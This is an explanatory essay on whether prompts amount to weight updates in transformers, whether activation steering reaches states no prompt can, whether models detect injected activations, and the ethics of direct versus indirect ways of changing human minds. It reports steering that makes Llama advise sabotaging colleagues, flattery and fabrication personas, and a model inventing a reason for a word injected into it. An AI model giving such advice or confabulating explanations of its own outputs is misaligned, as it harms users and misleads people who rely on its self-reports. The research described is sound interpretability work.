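Three apples at £1 each cost the same as one apple at £3, so tripling the price of one apple has the same effect on the bill as buying three. A transformer also multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, so changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the inputs.

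A transformer represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to the token being processed. I will call this token the query, using the term only as the papers do, to mean the token whose output we want to compare. A feed-forward network then starts by multiplying the result by a matrix of weights, W.

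Let a be the attention layer's output for the query without the prompt, and let d be the change that the prompt makes to it. With the prompt, the network starts by computing W(a + d). To get the same result without the prompt, we need to add a matrix P, the patch, to W so that

(W + P)a = W(a + d).

Since Wa appears on both sides, this only requires that Pa = Wd. Dherin and colleagues use the patch

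P = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying this patch by a gives Wd times aᵀa / |a|². Since aᵀa is the same number as |a|², only Wd remains, as required. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as it would have received with the prompt, so it produces the same output. The only condition is that a is not zero.

The patch has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, aᵀ. Rank one is enough because the patch only has to give the right result for one vector, a. Infinitely many other matrices would also work, since adding any matrix that maps a to zero doesn't change the result. Dherin and colleagues chose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum.

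Suppose a prompt tells a model to say whether something is a plant or an animal, and the query is "cat". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the vectors have only two entries and that

W = [[1,0],[0,2]], a = (1,0), d = (0,1),

where each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. With the prompt, a + d = (1,1), and W turns this into (1,2). Suppose that (1,2), or any positive multiple of it, leads the model to answer "animal". To find the patch, we calculate Wd = (0,2) and |a|² = 1, which gives P = [[0,0],[2,0]]. The patched matrix is [[1,0],[2,2]], and it turns (1,0) into (1,2). The model now answers "animal" without the prompt.

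For "dog", let a = (0,1) and d = (1,0). With the prompt, the model again computes W(1,1) = (1,2) and answers "animal". The "cat" patch has no effect on "dog" because the vectors for the two words are at right angles, so the patched matrix turns (0,1) into (0,2), just as the original does. Reproducing the prompt's effect on "dog" requires a separate patch, [[0,1],[0,0]].

Adding the two patches happens to work for both words. The matrix becomes [[1,1],[2,2]], which turns both (1,0) and (0,1) into (1,2). Suppose that for "oak" a = (1,1) and d = (1,−1). With the prompt, the model computes W(2,0) = (2,0), which we can take to mean "plant". The doubly patched matrix gives (2,4), so the model classifies "oak" as an animal. No single patch to W would match the prompt on all three words, because "cat" and "dog" already determine all four entries of the patched matrix.

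In most real transformers, a copy of the attention layer's output skips the feed-forward network and rejoins the result afterwards. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add d at that point, which resembles activation steering. In a model with many blocks, they patch each block in turn, so that every block outputs the same numbers as it would have with the prompt.

### Testing the equivalence

Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs of the prompted model and the patched model agreed to about one millionth. Since the proof guarantees exact agreement, the remaining difference comes from rounding. The test therefore confirms that the formulas work in ordinary computer arithmetic, but it isn't evidence about how models learn.

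In another experiment, they gave a trained transformer a growing number of regression examples in its prompt and calculated the patch for each number of examples. They also fine-tuned the weights of its feed-forward networks on the same examples. Prompting and fine-tuning reduced the model's errors in similar ways, and the patches pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning. This suggests that, at least on regression, the patch resembles what a model would learn by training. Deutch and colleagues' objection to the earlier comparisons suggests repeating the experiment with an untrained transformer as a control, since it would have patches too.

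Dherin and colleagues also describe a learning process. They add the prompt one token at a time, compute the patch after each token, and show that the resulting series of weights has the form of gradient descent. But they concede that this form is "an algebraic consequence" of how the updates add up. Any series of changes can be written this way. Someone could describe a week of share prices as gradient descent by defining, for each day, a "loss" that falls in whichever direction the price moved, but this would not show that the market works by minimizing a loss.

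They reply that the interesting part is what each step contains. The step for a given token measures how much that token changes the attention layer's output, and is zero if the token makes no difference. They also show that, in the simplified setting without softmax, suitable weights make the whole process equal to one step of ordinary gradient descent on a regression problem. This does connect the process with learning, but von Oswald and colleagues had already found that connection, and it again depends on specially chosen weights.

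Researchers also disagree about how much a model learns from examples in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues cite one study in which replacing the correct labels with random ones reduced performance surprisingly little, which suggests that the examples mainly trigger an ability the model already has. They also cite a later study in which larger models did learn from switched labels. A patch exists in both cases, so its existence isn't evidence for one account over the other.

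### Extensions to other models

The original proof covered a standard type of transformer, and two later papers extended it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) derives patches for every position in a text and every block, and includes the normalisation steps that most language models use. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formulas in a five-layer transformer trained on regression.

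This result makes it harder to see prompting as literal retraining, because different positions need different patches. The test sequences had 51 positions, so if the patches were real changes to the weights, each block would need up to 51 versions of the same matrix to process one sequence, but the real model uses the same version throughout.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers the designs of current language models. Google's Gemma models, for example, lack the stored numbers to which Dherin and colleagues added d, so Goldwaser and colleagues adjusted the numbers by which each block scales its output. They also patched two matrices at the start of the feed-forward network instead of one. They proved similar results for the designs of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and several other families.

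In one test, researchers asked a small Gemma 3 model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and patched the weights. When numbers were stored at high precision, the patched model chose the same tokens as the prompted one. At the lower precision that companies often use to save memory, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the method sometimes divides by numbers very close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised agreement to 100%. The method also worked when the prompt included an image, and with Falcon 7B, a model from another developer.

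The researchers calculated new patches before every token, rather than storing the request in the weights once and then letting the model write. Each set of patches depended on the request and on all the words of the forecast so far. To find the patches, they first ran the original model with the full text and recorded its activations. The patched model could therefore write the forecast without the request only because another run of the model had already processed the request.

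### A single patch for every query

A patch that worked for many queries would be more useful, but an exact one doesn't generally exist, so Dherin and colleagues looked for the best compromise. For a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they calculated the patch that would replace a prompt for each of up to 100 queries, then found the single matrix that best reproduced the effects of all these patches. They tested it on 100 new queries. A matrix based on only a few queries did well on those and badly on the new ones, much as the combined patch for "cat" and "dog" fails on "oak". As they included more queries, the gap narrowed and the results came close to those of the prompted model.

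In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025) develop the same approach to store a prompt's effect permanently. They combine a fixed matrix with a fixed vector and call the result a "thought patch". They prove that the best matrix is a sum of rank-one patches. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, this method can absorb complex prompts well enough for a model to generate longer texts.

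Unlike the exact patches, a thought patch can be a real change to a model. Once someone adds it to the weights, it stays after they delete the prompt and affects every later conversation with that copy of the model. A company that installed one would have retrained its model, though by an unusual method, whereas a user who types a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

### What the equivalence leaves out

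Dherin and colleagues call their weight updates "implicit" because the computer never calculates P, adds it to W or stores the result. During a conversation, the program may keep some activations so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again, but these are not weights. If a user deletes the instruction about plants and animals and then types "cat", the model responds as if it had never received the instruction. Many people can also use the same weights at the same time without affecting one another's answers, which would be impossible if every prompt changed those weights.

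A model with the "cat" patch gives the same output as the prompted model only for "cat". Their outputs differ for "dog", just as the calculator that always shows 56 is wrong for six times eight. The two models are therefore different even for someone who thinks that where the computer keeps its numbers is a technical detail and that only a model's outputs matter.

The defender could respond by calculating a new patch for each query, as Goldwaser and colleagues did for each token, so that the outputs would always match. Similarly, the brain stimulator's results matched those of the engineer's argument because its careful operator had read the report. But calculating the patches requires running the prompt through the original model. If the prompt had asked for a cheerful robot, the patches would have been different only because that run would have been different. The patches copy the effect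 of reading the prompt, so we can't use them to explain how the model read it.

Goldwaser and colleagues describe the updates as more than algebraic rearrangements because they too can write them as steps of gradient descent. This reason is weak, since any series of changes can be written that way. They are more careful when discussing limitations, writing that the equivalence "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

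The equivalence also holds too widely to show that prompting is a kind of learning. Random letters have a patch just as a good explanation does, and a model with random weights has patches for both, although it can't understand either. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on attention and would hold for any layer that can take in context before a feed-forward network. If having a patch were enough to count as retraining, every token that affected a model's output would retrain it.

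A person can accept that some change of weights would have had the same effect as a prompt and still deny that prompting is retraining. Two processes can produce the same output and still be different, just as persuading someone differs from drugging them even though both physically change the brain. Buying three apples instead of one raises the bill as much as tripling the price would, but only the price change affects the next customer. Similarly, a change of weights can affect how the model responds to later prompts in other conversations.

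## Whether a prompt can reproduce an edited activation

A change of weights can copy a prompt's effect on a single token, but it is less clear whether a prompt can copy the effect of activation steering, in which an engineer edits the activations directly. An edited state is *prompt-reachable* if some text would have produced the same activations in the unmodified model. In that case steering is only a shortcut, but otherwise it can put a model into states that no prompt could produce.

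### Evidence and prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same quantity. On this account, a model behaves as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior, the probability it had before any evidence.

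Their formula gives the log odds that the model will answer in line with the concept. An outcome with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of this number. They are zero when p is 50% and rise as p rises. The formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a and γ determine how much steering and examples count, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before.

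Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples contribute √N. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. With steering of strength 1, it reaches them after 16, because 2 − 6 + √16 = 0, and with strength 2, after four. In this invented case, a user who can't steer the model can get the same answers by adding examples.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that the model rarely adopts, including narcissism and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that matched the persona, then a new statement and a question about whether the model would say such a thing. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples and the strength of the steering, fitted the four constants to the results at some strengths, and predicted the model's answers at the others. The predictions correlated with the results at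 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need to switch to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

The formula broke down when the steering was very strong, and it covers only concepts that either apply or don't. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A good fit also doesn't show that steering changes the prior instead of adding evidence, because both add to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

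A more basic limit is that the formula predicts only average answers. Two runs of a model can produce the same answer with very different activations, so the formula could be exactly right even if no prompt reproduced a steered state.

### Why an edit almost never matches a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. They argue that the mapping from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space.

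1. Prompts are countable. A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so someone could in principle list every prompt one after another.
2. Activations lie in a continuous space. Each prompt gives its last token one point in this space, and the points that no prompt reaches are what Mishra and colleagues call "holes".
3. Distinct prompts almost surely give distinct activations. They take this step from earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues.

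The first two steps nearly prove that no prompt can reproduce an activation after someone adds a randomly chosen vector to it. If an activation were a single number and every prompt produced a whole number, adding a random number with endless decimal places would almost never give another whole number.

Engineers usually compute a steering vector, rather than choosing one at random, by averaging the activations from prompts that show a trait and subtracting the average from prompts that don't. If activations were points on a number line, this might give 5 − 3 = 2. Adding 2 to an activation of 7 would then give 9, which might be the activation of another prompt. A proof that no prompt can reproduce a steered activation has to rule out such coincidences.

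Mishra and colleagues do so by treating the distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in it. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues had used the same method to compare two ordinary prompts.

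"Almost surely" therefore means with probability one when the weights start from a random draw. Training changes the weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite number of training steps does not make distinct prompts produce the same activation, and Mishra and colleagues use this result to extend their theorem to trained models. Someone could still build a model in which a match occurs, or choose a vector that turns one prompt's activation at a particular token into another's. In the second case, the theorem implies that the activations will almost surely differ again at the next token.

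### Recovering the prompt from the activations

If each prompt produces its own pattern of activations, we should be able to recover the prompt from the pattern. Nikolaou and colleagues designed a procedure called SipIt to do this. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with between 0.5 billion and about 1 billion weights. It recovered the original prompts from their natural activations. They then steered the models and gave SipIt the steered activations. For every model and every prompt, the search failed at the first token because no token came close to producing those activations.

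One prompt was a question about how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. Llama's usual answer recommended clear goals, new skills and a strong network. When Mishra and colleagues added a vector for an "evil" persona, the answer warned against wasting time on mediocre people and suggested sabotaging anyone who got in the way. They then had the procedure accept the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This produced the original question, word for word, and Llama answered it with the usual advice. In most other cases the nearest text was also the original prompt, and the exceptions differed from it only slightly.

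The test is weaker evidence than the theorem. SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, and a longer prompt might have come closer. For example, a person who wanted ruthless career advice would presumably add a sentence asking for it, and SipIt could never find that longer prompt. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment could search every possible prompt.

The nearest-text result also shows that distance in activation space can be a poor guide to behaviour. The steered activations were closer to those of the original question than to those of any other text SipIt tried, yet steering led to very different advice.

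### What exact equality leaves open

The theorem concerns whether a prompt can reproduce an activation exactly. If an engineer adds a random vector too small to change a single word of the model's output, the resulting activations are still almost surely unreachable by any prompt, just as those of the "evil" persona are. Unreachability is therefore not evidence that a state is strange or far from the states that prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt could come.

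Two ordinary prompts, such as "Be brief, please" and "Please be brief", also almost surely produce different activations, although a model may respond to them in the same way. Unlike these activations, which each come from a single prompt, a steered state comes from no prompt at all. But if two prompts can lead to the same answer through different activations, a prompt and a steered model can too. Mishra and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. Their theorem is about internal states, and a prompt might still produce the same words.

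Real computers complicate the second step of the argument because they store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a model stores the activation of one token as 2,000 numbers of 16 bits each, which allows 2^32,000 different patterns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more than 2^33,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must produce the same pattern at their last token. This doesn't prove that a prompt can produce a particular steered state, but we can no longer rule that out by counting alone. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of rounding, although Mishra and colleagues found that their experimental results also held in a version of Llama with very coarse rounding.

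The theorem and the Bayesian account are compatible. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and learning from examples are not equivalent inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues can accept this and still predict how many examples would have the same effect on the model's answers as a given amount of steering.

The counting step also fails for people. Loudness and brightness vary continuously, so nobody could list everything a person might see or hear. There may still be brain states that no experience could produce, but showing this would take evidence about brains. The mice with an artificial memory are a possible example, since perhaps no odour activates only the cluster of nerve endings that the light did. Even so, the mice later avoided the real smell, so the state the light produced may have been close enough to one an odour produces for the memory to carry over.

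### Steering that imitates a prompt

Researchers have tried to make the two methods more alike by designing steering that copies what prompts do. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) start by treating a prompt as a form of steering. They run a model on the same response with and without an added instruction, then subtract the activations without the instruction from those with it. The difference at each token is the vector that the instruction in effect added.

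Ordinary steering usually adds the same vector with the same strength at every token. An instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. It had more effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore built a method that keeps a fixed direction in each layer but calculates the strength for each token from that token's own activations. They trained it to minimise the difference between the steered and prompted activations.

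Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three models with personas for evil, flattery and making things up. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, on a scale up to 100. When the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, the best-known kind of steering scored between 29 and 35. The version that imitates prompts in every layer scored 93, 96 and 84, while the prompts scored 92, 96 and 72. The imitation may beat the prompts because the researchers trained it only on cases where the prompt had worked. It also beat prompting on AxBench, a test with hundreds of concepts, though in the smaller of two models its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

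Their comparison of activations bears more directly on the theorem. They measured how far apart the activations were for several instructions that all asked Llama 3.2 3B to flatter the user. From the tenth layer on, the imitation produced activations closer to those of the instruction it replaced than an equivalent instruction did. So even if no edited state exactly matches a prompted one, some edited states can be closer to the state a prompt produces than the state produced by another prompt with the same meaning.

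This closeness holds for edits that someone has trained to resemble a prompt, but a prompt may not come as close to other edits. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered a single layer, its activations were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. The gap shrank in later layers, as if the model partly recovered from the disturbance.

Imitation was also less effective than prompting for some kinds of instruction. Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of instructions about answer format with the best version of imitation and 86% with prompting. Some of these instructions specify a detail, such as how many sections to include, and a single vector for "sections" can't encode the number. Heyman and Vandeputte also conclude that one direction per layer is too simple to capture what certain prompts do.

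### Steering a single token

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when editing one existing token could replace adding a prompt token. They look at a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. The head's output is a weighted average of what the earlier tokens contribute.

Suppose two earlier tokens contribute 2 and 4 with weights of 1 each, so the average is 3. Adding a prompt token that contributes 10 with a weight of 2 raises the average to (2 + 4 + 20)/4 = 6.5. An engineer could instead leave out the prompt token and edit the second token to replace both, contributing 8 with a weight of 3. The average is again (2 + 24)/4 = 6.5.

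Assuming that everything else in the context stays fixed, Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable edit exists if it is possible to change how much attention the token receives without changing what it contributes. However, the weights depend on which token is attending. If a later token gave the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 2, the prompted average would be about 5.3, and the same edit would generally no longer match it.

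The match still holds for some later tokens, and Zhu and Zhu show that the error at each of the others grows at most in proportion to its distance from the tokens where the match holds. Longer prompts and edits to more tokens usually make a match harder to keep. Tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open-weights model, showed the same pattern. Zhu and Zhu write that they have not established an equivalence for a whole model, where a change in one layer alters what every later layer receives.

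Their result suggested a practical method, *prefix steering*, which steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and damaged the model's general abilities less. It could even determine how a model wrote its final answer to a mathematics problem after long reasoning. Ordinary prompts did well at making responses positive or polite and at getting models to put a final answer in a box. Steering was better at getting them to leave the box out, perhaps because the models tend to use one.

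Zhu and Zhu used standard vectors for prefix steering, not the ones from their proof, so its success doesn't show that the edits matched any prompt. They also don't know how its influence lasts. The altered activations might keep affecting later tokens, or the first few words might be enough to shape the rest. If the words are enough, someone could paste them into an unmodified model and get a similar continuation. A prompt could then produce most of the response, even though it couldn't reproduce the edit that started it.

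### Whether a model can notice an edit

An engineer with access to a model's activations can tell whether someone has edited them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report such edits themselves. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey then added a vector for a word such as "bread", computed by subtracting the model's average activations for other words from its activations when asked about bread.

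Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. It often reported the injection before writing anything related to the word, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model could sometimes name the word and still copy the sentence correctly, which suggests that it didn't mistake the injection for text.

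The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. An edit could also make a model accept words that weren't its own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its earlier activations, the model tended to say that it had meant the word and to make up a reason.

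In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 words on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, but neither named the right word more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When they stopped steering before the model began its answer, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right word much less often. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

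Some of these reports may have come from a general tendency to say yes. In one setting, steered Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it was clearly more likely to report one in itself, and Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on those layers.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a test in which three models had to identify which of ten positions in a text contained an injection. All three did better than the 10% expected from guessing, and a tendency to say yes can't explain that result. When the experimenters wrote the word into the text instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked out its position. This is fairly good evidence that the models can sometimes distinguish an edit from text with the same content. But the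 experimenters first selected the 300 words on which each model did best, so the result may not hold for other words.

The models did worse than chance when the injected vector pointed in a random direction, even though it was just as large. Lindsey's random vectors also had to be stronger than the word vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Yet a random vector almost surely takes a model to a state that no prompt can reach, just as the vector for "bread" does. So the models can't simply be detecting that no text would have produced their activations. Researchers could test this further with an edit that gives one token exactly the activation it would have had under another prompt, to see whether the model detects that too.

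## What the argument implies for the ethics of changing minds

Suppose a court has convicted Callum of assault and wants to make him less likely to hit anyone again. It could order him to attend a twelve-week anger management course, or to take a drug that reduces aggression. Criminal justice systems already use measures of both kinds. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Personal Integrity*, list rehabilitation programmes and cognitive behavioural therapy alongside drugs that lower sexual desire, which some offenders must take as a condition of parole. In May 2025, the UK government was considering making such drugs mandatory for sex offenders, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction*.

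### Two ways to treat the means equally

Many people would let the court order the course but hesitate over the drug. Anyone who decides that the two don't differ morally in themselves has to give up one of these reactions. A permissive reader says that since the court may order the course without Callum's agreement, it may also order an equally safe and effective drug. A cautious reader starts from the view that the court shouldn't drug Callum without his agreement, and concludes that it shouldn't make him take a course designed to change his character either.

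Even if the argument from physical mediation were sound, it would show only that the course and the drug deserve equal treatment, not how strict that treatment should be. Greely's view of safe and effective brain interventions fits a permissive reading, while Levy's worry that ordinary influences threaten autonomy more often than direct ones fits a cautious reading. A cautious reader could also point to prison, which is notorious for its psychological side effects. But as Ligthart and colleagues observe, people seldom think that the mental effects of proportionate punishment infringe prisoners' rights over their minds.

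Douglas makes a related comparison in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*. People who accept short, mild imprisonment but reject safe compulsory injections seem to think that the right to bodily integrity is harder to override than the rights to free movement and association. Douglas finds no clear support for this view in judgements about cases outside criminal justice, in the harm that injections do, or in the threat they pose to a person's agency, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it. If he is right, someone could conclude either that it is permissible for courts to order more injections or that they imprison people too readily.

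The court might try to avoid the problem by offering Callum the drug in exchange for a shorter sentence. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* distinguishes compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, from coercion, which makes the consequences of choosing it too severe. Callum could refuse the offer, but the prospect of prison might put so much pressure on him that his consent would be invalid. The pressure would be the same if the court offered him the course on those terms.

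History gives some reason for caution about the drug. The Uehiro Oxford Institute acknowledges that such treatments may be more effective and humane than prison, but also points to a record of misguided and coercive psychosurgery. This record is a reason to distrust officials who have power over prisoners' brains. But states have also misused indirect means, such as the re-education of political prisoners, so history doesn't clearly favour compulsory courses over the drug.

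Both readings also assume that Callum, rather than his circumstances, needs to change. In his comment on Focquaert and Schermer, Bublitz asks whether a society that permanently medicates some of its members so that they can cope should reform its schools or workplaces instead. If Callum gets into fights only when he works nights as a bouncer, a different job might do more good than the course or the drug.

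### A series without a sharp boundary

Perhaps direct and indirect means differ only by degree. Imagine five people who try to stop Callum from fighting.

1. A friend argues that he will lose his job if he goes back to prison.
2. A teacher shows him a moving film about a man who died from a single punch.
3. A psychologist pairs pictures of fights with a foul smell until the pictures alone make him feel sick.
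4. A nurse gives him a sedative that leaves him too drowsy to fight.
5. A surgeon destroys a small area of his brain.

There are also cases in between. The film could include more argument or less, and the teacher could show it so often that it began to work by conditioning. Small steps can add up to a large difference, as the minutes between noon and midnight do. So the friend and the surgeon can differ morally even if no small step between them makes a moral difference.

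The order of the series also depends on what we measure, so anyone who calls one method worse than another should say in what respect. By responsiveness to reasons, the friend ranks first, because Callum could reply that he has already lost his job. The film ranks lower, and the other three are roughly level, since none of them depends on whether fighting is a bad idea. By how long the effects last, the sedative is the mildest of the five, because it wears off within hours, while the effects of a good argument can last a lifetime. Surgery carries by far the greatest risk of injury.

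Human rights courts already judge infringements on a gradual scale. As Ligthart and colleagues explain, a state generally needs stronger reasons to justify a more severe infringement. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, making people wear seat belts doesn't infringe the right to private life. Taking saliva from someone's cheek by force does, even though it is brief and usually painless, but a state can justify it with a good enough reason. No reason can justify torture or inhuman or degrading treatment. Ligthart and colleagues have no doubt that implanting electrodes in someone's brain without valid consent would count as such treatment, but they doubt that safe stimulation through the scalp would. Where the absolute ban begins depends on circumstances such as how long the treatment lasts and the victim's age and health. Judges can set this limit without believing that it marks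 a natural boundary.

The law is less clear about interference with minds than with bodies. Interference must have "sufficiently adverse" effects to infringe the right to private life, and the European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether secretly making someone happier would qualify.

### What could give a line moral weight

Even a sharp distinction may not matter morally, as the one between tablets and injections shows. In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz therefore argues first that direct and indirect interventions differ, and then that the difference should matter to the law.

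Control could explain why such a difference matters. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas apply three tests from the debate about nudges to brain implants: whether the person can observe the influence, whether it leaves her rationality intact, and whether she can easily resist it. They imagine Maria, a journalist with severe epilepsy, whose implant predicts seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses. An app informs her of each intervention and lets her veto it. Her seizures have fallen from one a week to one or two a year, which gives her more control over what she can safely do. The implant is a direct intervention, but it passes all three tests.

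Robert, another imaginary patient, has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies his emotions. Whenever he starts to worry about a stressful job offer in a distant city, the implant calms him. He takes the job without properly appreciating the risks, and his health suffers. Alex has an implant that makes him want to rest when too much studying might cause a seizure. He finds the urge hard to resist, but Kiener and Douglas think the implant can still promote his autonomy by freeing him from frequent seizures. Someone who cares about control therefore has to consider both each pulse and the person's life as a whole. Knowing that all three implants influence the mind directly doesn't help with either.

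The distinction between direct and indirect influence could also matter ethically if direct interventions required consent and indirect influence did not. Medical ethics comes close to this in practice. In *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) start from the standard view that doctors need valid consent to treat a patient who can decide for herself. They point out that people discuss this requirement much less often for psychological treatment.

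One reason may be that lawyers usually explain medical consent in terms of the body. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, quote textbooks that base the consent requirement on the wrong of touching people without permission, and a therapist who only talks doesn't touch the patient. But touching may not be the only reason consent matters. Douglas and Forsberg compare a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee with one who slips an asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. They think the first act is more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. If this is because the antidepressant affects the customer's mind, there is a reason to ask for consent to psychological treatment too.

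Someone could still defend a lighter requirement for therapy, because talking is usually less risky than surgery and a patient who keeps coming back and answering questions seems to agree to it. But these reasons don't depend on whether the treatment is direct, since a patient who takes her own tablet every morning also seems to agree. They are also much weaker if the therapist conceals the method or, as with Callum's course, a court orders the patient to attend.

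*Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* rejects the view that nobody should ever use drugs or other brain interventions on offenders without their informed consent. It considers requirements that allow rare exceptions more plausible. It also suggests that the way criminal justice systems currently use mandatory treatments may support requiring consent. If so, the requirement might depend on how states behave as well as on how the treatments work.

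A right over one's own mind could matter too, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about what it covers. Mendlow (2018) describes a right to be free from "direct and forcible manipulation" of one's mind, which would probably cover a compulsory drug but not a compulsory lecture. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test from David Birks and Alena Buyx that doesn't mention directness. They hold that we can interfere with someone's mental integrity by intentionally creating or changing a desire without engaging the person's autonomous thought. This would cover the psychologist's foul smell as well as the drug, but not the friend's argument.

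Even a right of this kind need not rule out every compulsory drug. According to Vallentyne, in *Neurointerventions*, Birks and Buyx think forcing such treatment on offenders is wrong unless something justifies it, because it intentionally interferes with mental states that are not bad. They don't argue that it is always wrong overall, so they could object to Callum's drug and still allow it if it were the only way to prevent a murder.

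### Bublitz and Merkel's proposed offence

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They propose a legal right to mental self-determination, which would protect people against severe interference by the state or anyone else. They also propose making it a crime to severely interfere with another person's mind.

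Douglas and Forsberg report that Bublitz and Merkel's examples of interference include both direct and indirect means. A restaurant adds an appetite stimulant to its customers' drinks, an online shop uses subliminal images, and someone secretly alters a person's brain activity through an implanted electrode. Bublitz and Merkel think the law's treatment of an influence should depend partly on its route into the mind, but an indirect influence can still violate the right they propose. By contrast, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose a right against the coercive or unconsented use of neurotechnology. That right would cover the electrode but not the subliminal images, although the shop's customers may have no more chance to object than the person with the electrode.

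Bublitz and Merkel argue that states obviously must not use devices to change citizens' desires and beliefs, and that there must therefore be a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg reply that this doesn't follow, since such interference could be wrong simply because it usually does more harm than good. They also doubt that a persuasive argument infringes mental integrity, even if it changes the listener's mind a great deal without consent. So a right of this kind must specify which means of influence it covers, as well as how severe the interference must be. Douglas and Forsberg leave the details of both open.

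The right would be much broader if minds extended beyond the skull. Tesink and colleagues argue that it would then protect things like Otto's notebook, so neurotechnologies would no longer be a uniquely serious threat. Some neurotechnologies might gain protection as parts of their users' minds.

### When two routes have the same effects

If Douglas and Forsberg's alternative explanation is right, means might matter only through their effects. People who hold this view can explain many common judgements by pointing out, for example, that drugs often have side effects and that someone who hears a bad argument can usually think again later. The view is harder to defend when two means have the same effects.

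Suppose one person makes a listener retch by telling a disgusting story, and another makes a guest retch by spiking his drink. Douglas and Forsberg think only the spiked drink infringes the victim's right to bodily integrity. They also imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping stranger with a tiny amount of sterile salt water, which has no noticeable effect. Entering the bedroom was already wrong, but the injection seems to make the intruder's conduct worse.

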